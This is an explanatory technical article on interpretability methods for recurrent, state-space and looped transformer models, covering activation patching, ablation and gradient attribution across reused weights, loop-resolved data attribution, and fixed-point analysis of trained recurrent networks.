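# Interpretability methods for recurrent, looped and state-space neural networks

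## What are recurrent, looped and state-space models, and what does interpretability look for in them?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by finding what information its internal numbers hold and which of its parts use that information. Most of its methods were developed for the transformer, which sends each word of a text once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, or parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Other networks use the same weights repeatedly. A recurrent neural network reuses them from one word to the next. A state-space model does the same with simpler arithmetic, and a looped transformer sends every word through the same layers several times before it produces an output. These designs have reached large scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report by the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a language model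 with 550 billion parameters that combines state-space layers with the transformer's attention layers.

### The ordinary transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. Each layer revises these vectors in two steps. Attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at each position into scores (logits), one for every token in the vocabulary, which give the probabilities of the next token.

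If $X$ is the matrix of all the vectors entering a layer, attention is, in the notation of Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*,

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{XW_QW_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)XW_V .$$

The three weight matrices produce a query, a key and a value for each position. The layer scores each query against the keys at its own and earlier positions, the softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values, weighted by those proportions. A layer usually has several such units, called heads, in parallel. The keys and values of past tokens don't change as the text continues, so a model in use stores them in a KV cache, which grows with every token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the cache size as 512 mebibytes for one full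 attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model after 32,000 tokens.

In a transformer, each token passes through each layer once. The number of serial steps, each of which must wait for the previous one to finish, therefore equals the number of layers, however long the text. This limits what a transformer can work out in a single pass. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a shell game, in which the model reads a long list of swaps of five objects and must work out where each object ends up. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this for lists of every length. One way around the limit is a chain of thought, in which each token the model writes comes back as input and starts another pass through the layers, and another is to reuse weights.

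### Recurrence in time

A classic recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and updates a hidden state, $h_t$:

$$h_t=F(h_{t-1},x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of the current token and $F$ is the same function at every step, typically a matrix multiplication followed by a squashing function such as tanh. The hidden state has a fixed size and is the only thing carried forward from earlier text, so anything that $F$ leaves out of $h_t$ is lost. The network performs one serial step per token, which suits the shell game because the state can hold the current arrangement and each swap can update it. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Transformers* that serial processing also makes training slow, because a chip cannot start on token 500 before it has finished token 499.

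State-space models remove that obstacle by making the update linear:

$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_th_t.$$

$A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ how the token enters it, and $C_t$ what the layer passes on. Nonlinear functions remain, but they sit outside the recurrence. In earlier models of this family the three coefficients were the same for every token. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made them depend on the token, an idea they call selection. Strictly, Mamba's underlying matrix $A$ stays fixed, and a token-dependent step size $\Delta_t$ enters through $A_t=\exp(\Delta_tA)$. In the simplest case, with one number of state per channel, the update reduces to

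$$h_t=(1-g_t)h_{t-1}+g_tx_t,$$

where the gate $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. A gate near 0 skips the token; a gate near 1 wipes the state and writes the token in. Older recurrent networks had gates of this kind too. On a test that requires a model to copy marked tokens out of randomly spaced filler, replacing fixed coefficients with selective ones raised accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%.

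Because the update is linear, a chip can process stretches of text in parallel and then combine the results. For two tokens, $h_2=A_2A_1h_0+A_2B_1x_1+B_2x_2$, and the matrix products can be grouped in any way. This method is called a parallel scan. Mamba updates its state once per token, but much of that sequence can be computed in a few parallel rounds, so counting updates overstates the number of serial steps. Merrill and colleagues report that Mamba falls under the same theoretical limit as the transformer and also cannot solve the shell game at every length.

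A richer $A_t$ gets past the limit. The recurrent layers of Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, use a rule with the name Gated DeltaNet, in which the hidden state is a matrix $S_t$:

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}(I-2\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)+v_tk_t^\top,\qquad y_t=S_tq_t.$$

As in attention, $q$, $k$ and $v$ stand for query, key and value. The last term of the update stores the value $v_t$ under the key $k_t$, and a later query that resembles the key retrieves it. The bracket changes what the matrix already held under that key, and $\alpha_t$ makes everything in the matrix fade. When $\beta_t$ is close to 1, the bracket flips the sign of the component along $k_t$. For $k_t=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, this swaps two entries, which is one move of the shell game.

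Linear recurrence limits recall, because a state of fixed size cannot hold an arbitrarily long text word for word, as a KV cache can. Olmo Hybrid therefore places one attention layer after every three recurrent ones. Merrill and colleagues prove, under the same conjecture as before, that such a mixture can solve a problem that neither kind of layer can solve alone, which is to follow a series of swaps among pointers and then look up the item that one of them points to. A recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid needs about 1 mebibyte of memory, compared with the 512 mebibytes for full attention. States can be larger than that while still being constant in size. The dimensions in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 120-billion-parameter hybrid, give about a million numbers for each Mamba layer.

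### Recurrence in depth

Looping goes back to the Universal Transformer of Dehghani and colleagues. Their model applies one block, made of attention and a transition function, again and again to all positions at once:

$$H^t=\mathrm{Block}(H^{t-1}+P^t).$$

$H^t$ holds the vectors of all tokens after $t$ rounds, and $P^t$ is a fixed signal that encodes each token's position and the round number. Here $t$ counts revisions of the same tokens, whereas in the recurrent network it counted tokens. The model could also learn to stop at a different round for each position. On question-answering puzzles, it averaged 2.3 rounds when the answer depended on one fact and 3.8 when it depended on three.

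Interest in looping revived in 2025 with the question of whether reasoning needs many parameters or only many steps. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared $k$ layers looped $L$ times with $kL$ separate layers. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer run once got nothing right, the same layer run 12 times scored 99.6%, and 12 separate layers scored 100%. In language modelling, 12 layers run twice predicted text less well than 24 separate layers and did worse on questions of memorised fact (9.3% against 11.2%), but did better on mathematical word problems (34.3% against 29.3%). So looping adds depth but does little to help a model store facts, at least at the scale of this experiment, where the full stack had about a billion parameters.

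Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, took looping to 3.5 billion parameters with a model by the name of Huginn. It has three parts. A prelude $P$ of two layers converts the input tokens $x$ into vectors $e$, a shared block $R$ of four layers runs $r$ times, and a coda $C$ of two layers produces the output probabilities $p$:

$$e=P(x),\qquad s_0\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),\qquad s_i=R(e,s_{i-1}),\qquad p=C(s_r).$$

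The loop starts from random noise, $s_0$. At every pass the block receives both its own last output and $e$ again, which is called input injection. Geiping and colleagues justify this by analogy with gradient descent, which improves a guess step by step and uses the data at each step. If the block received $e$ only at the start, the result would depend on the loop's starting state. With injection, they want the loop to settle into the same steady state (a fixed point) from any starting state. They also drew the number of loops at random during training, around a mean of 32, so that users could choose it later. At 32 loops, Huginn's eight stored layers make $2+4\times32+2=132$ virtual layers.

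*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a family of looped models with a simpler design. The whole stack, 24 layers in the smaller model and 48 in the larger, runs four times, with no prelude, coda or input injection. After each loop, a small exit gate computes a probability of stopping. The model is designed to take its output from the first loop at which the accumulated probability passes a threshold, but the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka observes that one public implementation always runs all four loops and picks an output afterwards.

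A looped transformer passes the residual stream, one vector per token, from each loop to the next. It carries information between tokens in the KV cache, as any transformer does, but each loop needs its own cache because the same layer produces different keys and values when its input vectors differ. Looping saves only on stored weights, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that cache memory for the shared block grows in proportion to the number of loops.

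### Continuous thoughts

A model that writes out a chain of thought squeezes each step of its reasoning into a single token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the squeeze. In their method, Coconut, the model's final hidden vector at one position becomes the input at the next, in the place where the embedding of a written token would go. If the latent stretch begins after position $i$, the inputs up to position $t$ are

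$$E_t=[e(x_1),\ldots,e(x_i),h_i,h_{i+1},\ldots,h_{t-1}],$$

with $e(x)$ for the embedding of a token and $h$ for a continuous thought. This is recurrence in both directions at once. Each thought has come through the full depth of the model, and it moves one position along the sequence when it goes back in. Earlier thoughts also stay within reach through attention, so the last vector need not carry everything.

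With $n$ thoughts the model makes $n+1$ passes. Hao and colleagues used GPT-2 with six thoughts on GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, seven passes take 84 layer executions in series before the answer begins. Accuracy with six thoughts was 34.1%, against 16.5% for a model that answered at once and 42.9% for one that wrote its reasoning out. Training replaced written steps with thoughts in stages, and without that schedule accuracy fell to 14.4%. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related method, CODI, which trains the model to match some of its hidden states to those of a teacher that reasons in text.

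| Model | Recurrence | What it carries forward | Size | Serial steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | time | hidden state in each layer | channels × state dimension, constant | one linear update per token, which a scan can regroup |
| Huginn | depth | latent state of each token | 5,280 numbers per token | 132 virtual layers at 32 loops |
| Ouro 1.4B | depth | residual stream of each token | 2,048 numbers per token | 96 virtual layers at 4 loops |
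| Coconut on GPT-2 | both | continuous thought | 768 numbers per thought | 84 layer executions with 6 thoughts |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | time, in three layers out of four | matrix state, plus a KV cache in the attention layers | 0.55 million numbers per recurrent layer | one linear update per token, rich enough for swaps |

Huginn, Ouro and Coconut keep a KV cache as well.

### What interpretability looks for

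Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, some pages later, the word "Harry" again. A good language model will then give "Potter" a high probability as the next word. Gu and Dao use this example to explain a task called induction, and we can also use it to introduce the tools.

A feature is a property of the input or the computation that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers it computes while running). For example, the vector at the position of "Potter" could represent the feature "the previous token was Harry".

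A circuit is a subset of components and connections that together carry out a task. The textbook circuit for induction in a transformer has two attention heads in successive layers. The first head writes the feature "the previous token was Harry" at the position of "Potter". When "Harry" appears again, the second head uses that feature to find the earlier position and copies "Potter" to the output. Hybrids can split such work between layer types. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that their linear-recurrence layers help build the query and their attention layers do the lookup.

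A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. For example, a probe might test whether the vector at the second "Harry" reveals which surname came before. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate vector and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Applying it after each layer would show where "Potter" becomes the top token. Hao and colleagues did something similar to a continuous thought and often found intermediate results of the calculation, although Coconut's training does not require the thoughts to be translatable into words.

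Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with zeros or an average, and measuring how much worse the model performs. If the probability of "Potter" drops sharply when a head is ablated, that head matters to the task.

Activation patching is more specific. Researchers run the model on two texts, one with "Harry Potter" and one with "Harry Truman". They then copy a single activation from the first run into the second and check whether the prediction shifts from "Truman" towards "Potter". If it does, that activation carries the surname, or something that leads to it.

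A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for features without a list of candidates. It learns to rewrite each activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For the vector at "Harry", the active directions might correspond to first names and to children's fiction. A person still has to look at many examples to decide what each direction means.

Induction also shows why architecture matters for interpretability. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on a simple version of the task, with 16 symbols and sequences of 256 tokens. It then solved sequences of a million tokens without error. Mamba has no attention heads, so the standard attention-head circuit cannot explain this result. The model has to store the pair in its hidden state and keep it there as it processes later tokens. A researcher who wants to patch the pair must first find where the state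 holds it and at which token to intervene.

The tools assume that layers are distinct. An ordinary transformer reuses every layer across positions, but each token passes through each layer only once, so "head 5 of layer 2" identifies both a component and a step in processing that token. In Huginn at 32 loops, each layer of the shared block acts as 32 virtual layers, and the same label doesn't identify which of them a finding concerns.

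Logit-lens charts and circuit diagrams also assume a fixed number of steps. A logit-lens chart has one column per layer, and a circuit diagram ends at a final row. But Ouro's exit gate can stop the model after any of four loops, Huginn's users can set the loop count, and a recurrent network takes more steps on longer text. Because the number of steps can change, a circuit that holds at four loops needs to be tested again at eight.

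The most important assumption is that each weight has one role. Ablation identifies what a component does by removing it. In a looped model, this removes the component from every loop at once, so the resulting damage combines its effects on all passes. The more the component's role changes between passes, the more misleading this is. Blayney and colleagues found relatively little change in the four looped models they examined. Over eight loops, a layer's attention pattern resembled its own pattern on other passes more than it resembled any other layer's. In Ouro, this resemblance broke down when the model ran for more loops.

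## How do patching, ablation and attribution change when the same weights run many times?

Researchers apply patching, ablation and attribution to a network with reused weights by unrolling it, which means drawing a separate copy of the reused part for every step. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes an unrolled recurrent network as a feedforward network (one without cycles) with the same parameters at every time step. A looped transformer unrolls the same way, with one copy of the shared block per loop. Every activation then has its own place in the unrolled graph, so a researcher can patch or ablate it as in an ordinary transformer. The researcher still has to choose which copies to intervene on and test whether a finding about one copy holds for the others.

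### The unrolled graph

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, name the nodes of a looped transformer's circuit by module and loop, because a layer and head number alone no longer identify a single step. Identifying a step also requires the token position. In a recurrent transformer that generates text, steps are ordered by layer, by input token and by round of generation. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), such a model can therefore be unrolled in more than one way, whereas a simple recurrent network can be unrolled in only one.

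The graph of connections to test also grows quickly with the number of loops. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an unrolled view of Huginn, which has 36 virtual layers at 8 loops and 132 at 32 loops. If each virtual layer can pass information to every later one, there are 630 pairs to test at 8 loops and 8,646 at 32. Testing heads or positions separately would increase these counts.

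A circuit drawn on this graph can name a component at one loop or at all loops. Naming the loop is exact but ties the result to one loop count, while omitting it gives a shorter description but assumes that the component does the same job each time. That assumption looks fair for attention heads. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) used eight statistics to describe where each head attends, and compared how much these changed between loops with how much they differed between heads. On a scale where 0 means that a head keeps a fixed role and 1 means that it has no lasting identity, eight looped models scored between 0.02 and 0.44, though the test covered only the last layer of each shared block.

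Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, estimated the average linear effect that a change in an intermediate state has on later states. In Huginn, this effect was almost identical across loops when measured over the same distance from each loop (cosine similarity 0.9991), as one would expect of a single program that runs repeatedly. The effect on the eventual answer, however, depended on when a layer ran and not on which weights it used. In that respect the looped model resembled a deeper transformer that "happens to reuse weights".

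### One loop or all of them

Ablating a component at one loop, while the other loops run normally, tests whether the answer depends on what the component does at that loop. Ablating it at every loop tests whether the model needs the component at all. The effects of the single-loop ablations don't sum to the effect of ablating the component at every loop.

For example, a residual block might add half the current state to itself, $h\to h+0.5h$. Starting from $h=1$, three loops give 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375. Ablating a loop means setting its addition to zero, so the state passes through unchanged.

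| Loops ablated | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.375 | 0 |
| any one | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| any two | 1.5 | 1.875 |
| all three | 1 | 2.375 |

The three single losses add up to 3.375, a good deal more than the 2.375 that the component contributes in total. Expanding the product shows why:

$$1.5^3=1+3(0.5)+3(0.5)^2+(0.5)^3.$$

The terms after the initial 1 are the contributions that pass through one loop, two loops and all three. Ablating a loop removes every contribution that passes through it, so adding up the effects of the three ablations counts each two-loop contribution twice and the three-loop contribution three times. Restoring a single loop in a run where all three are off adds only 0.5, so the three gains sum to 1.5 and leave out every contribution that passes through more than one loop.

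Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, draw the same distinction for ordinary transformers. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for a behaviour, and copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Ablation can understate a component's importance when other components compensate for its loss. In one study they cite, backup components made up for about 70% of the ablated component's effect. In a looped model, an obvious candidate backup for any head is the same head one loop later. If it does compensate, the losses from ablating the head in each loop separately would add up to less than the loss from ablating it in every loop, the opposite of the arithmetic example. Only an ablation over several consecutive loops would then reveal how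 much the head matters.

Cutting off the last loops is an especially easy way to ablate a range, but Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) show in *Beyond Depth Truncation* that it changes several things at once. The model applies its blocks fewer times, it performs less distinct computation, and its output layer receives a kind of state that did not occur in training. They separated these effects in Sona, their own 543-million-parameter mathematics model, which runs two shared blocks four times each. Cutting the eight passes to one raised the prediction error by 1.43 nats (units of log-probability). Repeating the first pass eight times closed 47.9% of that gap. Replacing the repeats with four distinct passes of the first block closed no more of it (−2.8%), and adding the second block closed the remaining 54.8%. Poor calibration of the output probabilities accounted for 25.6% of the gap, which overlaps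 with the other shares.

The −2.8% is weaker evidence against looping than it looks, because passes through the same block share their weights. A repeated pass therefore differs from a normal one mainly in its loop index, and it still works on a changing state, so some of the 47.9% may be useful computation. The calibration problem is easier to interpret and fix. Training for 1,000 more steps with random loop counts cut its share from 29.9% to 5.1%, while the same amount of training at a fixed count left it almost unchanged.

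### Patches that fade

In the arithmetic example, adding 1 to the state after the first loop raises the output by 2.25, because each later loop multiplies the change by 1.5. If the block is instead $h\to 0.5h+1$, where the constant represents an input added at every loop, it moves every state towards 2, and the same change shrinks to 0.25 by the end. So a patch with little effect on the output may have carried irrelevant information, or later loops may have pulled the state back towards its unpatched value.

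Zhang and colleagues found that patches can last or fade in small looped transformers. Their models had to multiply a series of permutations and give the resulting arrangement after each one. The team overwrote the state with a false value at positions the model had already solved. In three of the four models, the false value stayed, with damage between 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is total. In the fourth, the damage was only 0.02 because the model repaired the value within a loop. The patched value would seem not to matter in that model if judged by its effect on the output, even though it is the answer itself.

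Looped models tolerate disturbances of the starting state much better when they receive the prompt again at every loop. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the starting state at the last position of the prompt. Ouro and LoopUS, which receive the prompt only once, produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state. Huginn and two other models that receive the prompt at every loop kept their usual rates of fluent answers and refusals with noise fifty times as large as the state, although the wording changed. These three models start from random noise anyway, so we can infer little from this result about the effect of a patch halfway through the loops. Ordinary transformers can also recover from disturbances. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes residual-stream states in one that drifted back towards their usual path after researchers displaced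 them.

Blayney and colleagues found that the states in many looped models settle into fixed points in later loops. Once a state has stopped changing, skipping a loop cannot change the output. Zhang and colleagues skipped single loops in 50 small models, and none lost an answer it had previously got right, even though the population these models came from ranged from complete failure to complete success on longer inputs. Interventions are more informative in the early loops, while the state is still changing.

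Editing weights cannot target a single loop, because every loop uses the edited weights. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by using gradients to select MLP weights that seemed important for a particular range of loops, then perturbing them. The perturbation did as much damage outside that range as inside it.

### Patching at a chosen loop

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, patched small looped transformers that had learned artificial versions of questions such as "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*". Answering requires finding the performer (John Lennon) and then his spouse (Yoko Ono). They corrupted the first half of the question, restored the clean activation at one layer of one loop at a time, and measured how far the answer recovered. Restoring any layer of the first loop had an effect. This fits a model that finds the intermediate person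 in the first loop and later reuses the same weights to find the spouse.

Using a similar sweep, Kohli and colleagues found that some of their models that appeared to follow chains of 80 facts could guess the answer from the last few relations. Patching on a 60-fact chain showed that the answer depended mostly on those relations, so they rebuilt the dataset to remove the shortcut.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, patched only part of what an attention head computes. They gave Ouro-2.6B texts in which people pass a letter along, and asked the model who holds the letter after a given number of handovers. After light fine-tuning on one to four handovers, the model failed every question about eight. Wu and colleagues then trained a linear map that adjusts the state before loops 2, 3 and 4, without changing the model's weights. With the map, Ouro answered 251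 of 256 eight-handover questions correctly.

To find out how the map worked, they recorded the attention patterns of 16 heads at loop 4 in the run with the map and copied them into the run without it. The second run kept its own values, so the patch changed where the heads attended but not the content at those positions. The patched run gave 248 correct answers. Patterns from the wrong loop, patterns from an unrelated puzzle and patches to other heads all scored zero. Only the wrong-loop control would be unnecessary in an ordinary transformer. Without it, the experiment would show that these heads matter to the task, but not that the timing of their attention matters.

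### Attribution through time

Patching needs a separate run for every location, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects instead. This is called attribution patching, and a positional version scores the edges of Mamba's graph at each token. In an unrolled network the gradients come from backpropagation through time, which Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe as ordinary backpropagation on the unrolled graph. For a shared weight $W$, a final loss $L$ and $T$ steps,

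$$\frac{dL}{dW}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{dL}{dh_T}\left(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_{s-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial W}.$$

The last factor is the direct effect of the weight at step $t$, with the incoming state held constant. The bracketed product of Jacobians, with later ones multiplying from the left, carries that effect through the remaining steps.

For the residual block, $L$ is the output and the weight is 0.5. Each loop's share of the gradient is the state entering it times the growth factor of the loops after it: $1\times2.25$ for the first loop, $1.5\times1.5$ for the second and $2.25\times1$ for the third. Each share is 2.25, so the total is 6.75. Multiplying one loop's share by the weight gives 1.125, which is exactly the drop in output from ablating that loop, because the output is linear in the weight of any one copy. Multiplying the total by the weight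 gives 3.375, which overestimates the 2.375 drop from ablating the block in all three loops.

Over many steps, the chain of Jacobians can make gradients explode or vanish, which makes recurrent networks hard to train. A factor of 1.5 per step magnifies a change about $4\times10^{17}$ times in 100 steps, and a factor of 0.5 reduces it to about $8\times10^{-31}$ of its size. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) explains a common remedy, clipping gradients to a fixed size, but this would distort an attribution score. A vanished gradient may be correct, since a small early change has almost no effect on the output in a block that pulls states back, but that gradient cannot predict what a large patch would do.

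Another remedy is truncated backpropagation, which propagates errors back only a fixed number of steps. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that a network trained this way cannot learn long-range correlations. If attribution uses gradients truncated in the same way, every step before the cut-off scores zero, however much it contributed to the output.

### Dividing a training example's influence among loops

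Gradients can also link a model's behaviour to its training data. TracIn, an existing method, scores the influence of a training example $z$ on a test example $z'$ by the similarity of their gradients at saved checkpoints. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, split this score by loop and call the result Step-Decomposed Influence (SDI). If $g_k$ is the gradient of the shared weights at checkpoint $k$, $\phi_{k,t}$ the part of it that comes from loop $t$, and $\eta_k$ the learning rate, the influence on loop $t$ is

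$$\mathcal I_t(z,z')=\sum_k\eta_k\,g_k(z)\cdot\phi_{k,t}(z').$$

Since the $\phi_{k,t}$ add up to the full gradient, the loop scores add up exactly to the TracIn score for the shared weights. For the earlier residual block, with one checkpoint, a learning rate of 1 and the same example used for training and test, TracIn gives $6.75^2\approx45.6$, and each loop's score is a third of that. Splitting the training gradient by loop as well produces a matrix whose entry $(s,t)$ links loop $s$ in training to loop $t$ in the test. Here all nine entries are about 5.1.

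Storing a full gradient for every example and loop would take too much memory, so SDI compresses the gradients with random projections during the backward pass. On a 135-million-parameter model with 32 loops, the compression introduced an error of about 3.9% and allowed batches of 40 examples, compared with 4 for the exact method.

The most convincing application is to parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A looped transformer trained on strings of up to 21 digits solved every 40-digit test string. On the input 0101..., its SDI scores rose and fell every four loops, so the researchers examined the hidden state and found it cycling through four clusters. They replaced the model's output layer with a table that assigns an answer to each cluster. The table was right on all held-out alternating strings and on about 93% of the ordinary 40-digit test strings.

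On Sudoku, the influence of training puzzles lasted into later loops for harder test puzzles, which also gained the most from extra loops. The difficulty of the training puzzles made little difference to when their influence occurred. On hard test puzzles, 25.3% of the influence of hard training puzzles fell in the second half of the 32 loops, compared with 24.3% for easy training puzzles.

The third test used a looped version of Nanochat, a chat model with 328 million parameters. On mathematical word problems, the last loop usually received at least half of the influence, however many loops the model ran. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model may keep an internal count of its loops. Vanishing gradients offer a simpler explanation that requires no counter. If every loop shrinks changes by a similar factor, influence falls geometrically with distance back from the output, regardless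 of the number of loops. SDI cannot distinguish between these explanations. It compares gradients, and the team acknowledges that it does not establish what removing a training example would do.

### A short protocol

1. **Choose the steps to fit the question.** To find out when a computation happens, patch one loop at a time and sweep across all of them, with most attention to the loops before the state settles. To find out whether the model needs a component, ablate it at every loop. Add ranges of two or more consecutive loops, in case a later loop makes up for the one removed.

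2. **Run the controls.** Copy a run's own activation back into it, which should change nothing. Repeat the patch at the wrong loop. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) supplies two more controls: a source text with the same rule but unrelated tokens, and an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. Also try random vectors of the same length as the patch. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), such vectors still produced the correct answer in 20.7% of cases.

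3. **Follow the patch.** After each later loop, measure the distance between the patched state and the normal one. If it shrinks to nothing, a weak effect on the output is no evidence that the information was irrelevant.

4. **Report the loops along with the result.** State the loop counts in training and in the experiment, the starting state, whether the input re-enters, and where backpropagation was cut off. Give single-loop and all-loop effects side by side, and repeat the main result at another loop count. If the experiment removes final loops, recalibrate the output probabilities first. Name the metric and the method of corruption too, since *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that these choices can change the conclusion. The checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) also asks for repeats with other random seeds and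 prompts.

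## How does fixed-point analysis explain a trained recurrent network?

A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so a researcher can hold the input constant and calculate how the update would change any hidden state. Fixed points are the states that the update leaves unchanged, and nearby states move toward them, away from them or around them. Fixed-point analysis locates these points and describes the movement nearby. A map of the fixed points applies to every run that passes through the same region, whereas patching tests one activation in one run. Sussillo and Barak (2012) introduced fixed-point analysis in *Opening the Black Box* because training specifies what a network should compute but not how.

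### One unit that stores one bit

A network with a single unit and no input that updates its state by $h\to\tanh(1.5h)$ has three fixed points, the solutions of $h=\tanh(1.5h)$, at 0 and about ±0.859. The slope of the update at a fixed point determines how nearby states move. This slope equals $1.5(1-h^2)$, which is 1.5 at 0 and about 0.39 at ±0.859. A small displacement from 0 therefore grows by half at every step, while a small displacement from either of the other two points shrinks to about 39% of its size. Starting from 0.1, the unit goes to 0.149, 0.220 and 0.318, and reaches 0.853 after ten steps. Starting from −0.1, it ends up near −0.859.

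So the unit stores one bit, the sign of its starting state. Each of the two outer fixed points is an attractor, and the states that converge to it form its basin of attraction. The unstable fixed point at 0 separates the two basins.

An input can flip the bit. With the update $h\to\tanh(1.5h+x)$, a one-step pulse larger than about 1.29 pushes a unit at −0.859 across the border, and the unit then climbs to 0.859 without further input. After a weaker pulse, it falls back. A constant input moves the fixed points themselves. Once $x$ exceeds about 0.21, the lower attractor and the border no longer exist, and every state converges to the upper attractor. At $x=0.22$, though, the update moves a state of −0.577 by less than 0.01. Such a state is called a slow point, and the unit spends many steps near it on its way up.

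### The procedure for larger networks

Plotting a curve can't reveal the fixed points of a network with hundreds of units, so Sussillo and Barak searched for them numerically. Their networks ran in continuous time. For networks with discrete steps, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the trained network on real inputs and collect hidden states to start the search from.
2. Choose a constant input $x^*$. Zero suits tasks in which the input arrives in brief pulses. If the input includes a lasting instruction, use its actual value.
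3. From each starting state, minimise
$$q(h)=\frac1N\lVert h-F(h,x^*)\rVert^2,$$
where $N$ is the number of units. This is the squared distance that one update moves the state, averaged over units, and it is zero only at a fixed point.
4. Sort the results into fixed points, where $q$ is zero to within numerical error, and slow points, where it is merely small.
5. At each point, compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, and find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
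6. Check that the linear system defined by these Jacobians predicts what the full network does.

Step 3 minimises $q$ because running the network leads only to attractors. In the one-unit example, a run that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.859, while minimising $q$ from 0.1 leads to the unstable point at 0. In larger networks, minimising $q$ can also find saddles, which attract states along some directions and repel them along others, so running the network forwards or backwards would miss them.

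An eigenvector of the Jacobian is a direction in which a small displacement keeps its direction and changes only in size, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor of change per step. (Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe rotation.) If $|\lambda|$ is below 1, the displacement decays, and if it is above 1, the displacement grows. The time constant

$$\tau=\left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

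is the number of steps in which it changes by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. An eigenvalue of 0.39 gives a time constant of about one step. An eigenvalue of 0.999 gives 1,000 steps, which is long enough to serve as memory.

Each eigenvalue has two eigenvectors, a right one $r_a$ and a left one $\ell_a$, and they play different parts. Near a fixed point for zero input, an input $x$ that arrived $k$ steps ago has shifted the current state by

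$$\sum_a\lambda_a^k\,r_a\,(\ell_a^\top J^{\mathrm{inp}}x),$$

where $J^{\mathrm{inp}}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the input. The left eigenvector selects how much of the input enters each mode, the right eigenvector gives the direction in which the network stores it, and $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction that remains.

A linear approximation can also be used around slow points. It is useful wherever its linear term is larger than both the movement at the point itself and the curvature that the approximation ignores. Few tasks need a memory that lasts forever, so a trained network may have slow points where a designer would have used fixed points.

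### Memory states, saddles and cycles

Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is the 3-bit flip-flop. The network has three inputs, which are silent except for occasional pulses of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input, regardless of the other two inputs, so the network must store eight combinations. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units, searched for fixed points starting from 600 of its states, and found 26. Eight are attractors, one for each combination. Sixteen are saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two have four unstable directions and no obvious use.

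The saddles play the same role as the border in the one-unit network. These saddles draw states in along all but one direction and send them out along that one, towards one attractor or another. To test whether the network uses them, Sussillo and Barak gradually raised the strength of the input pulse from 0 to 1 for a single transition. The state passed closer and closer to the saddle, then switched to the new memory. Training produced this layout, which is less tidy than a designed one because some pairs of attractors have more than one saddle between them.

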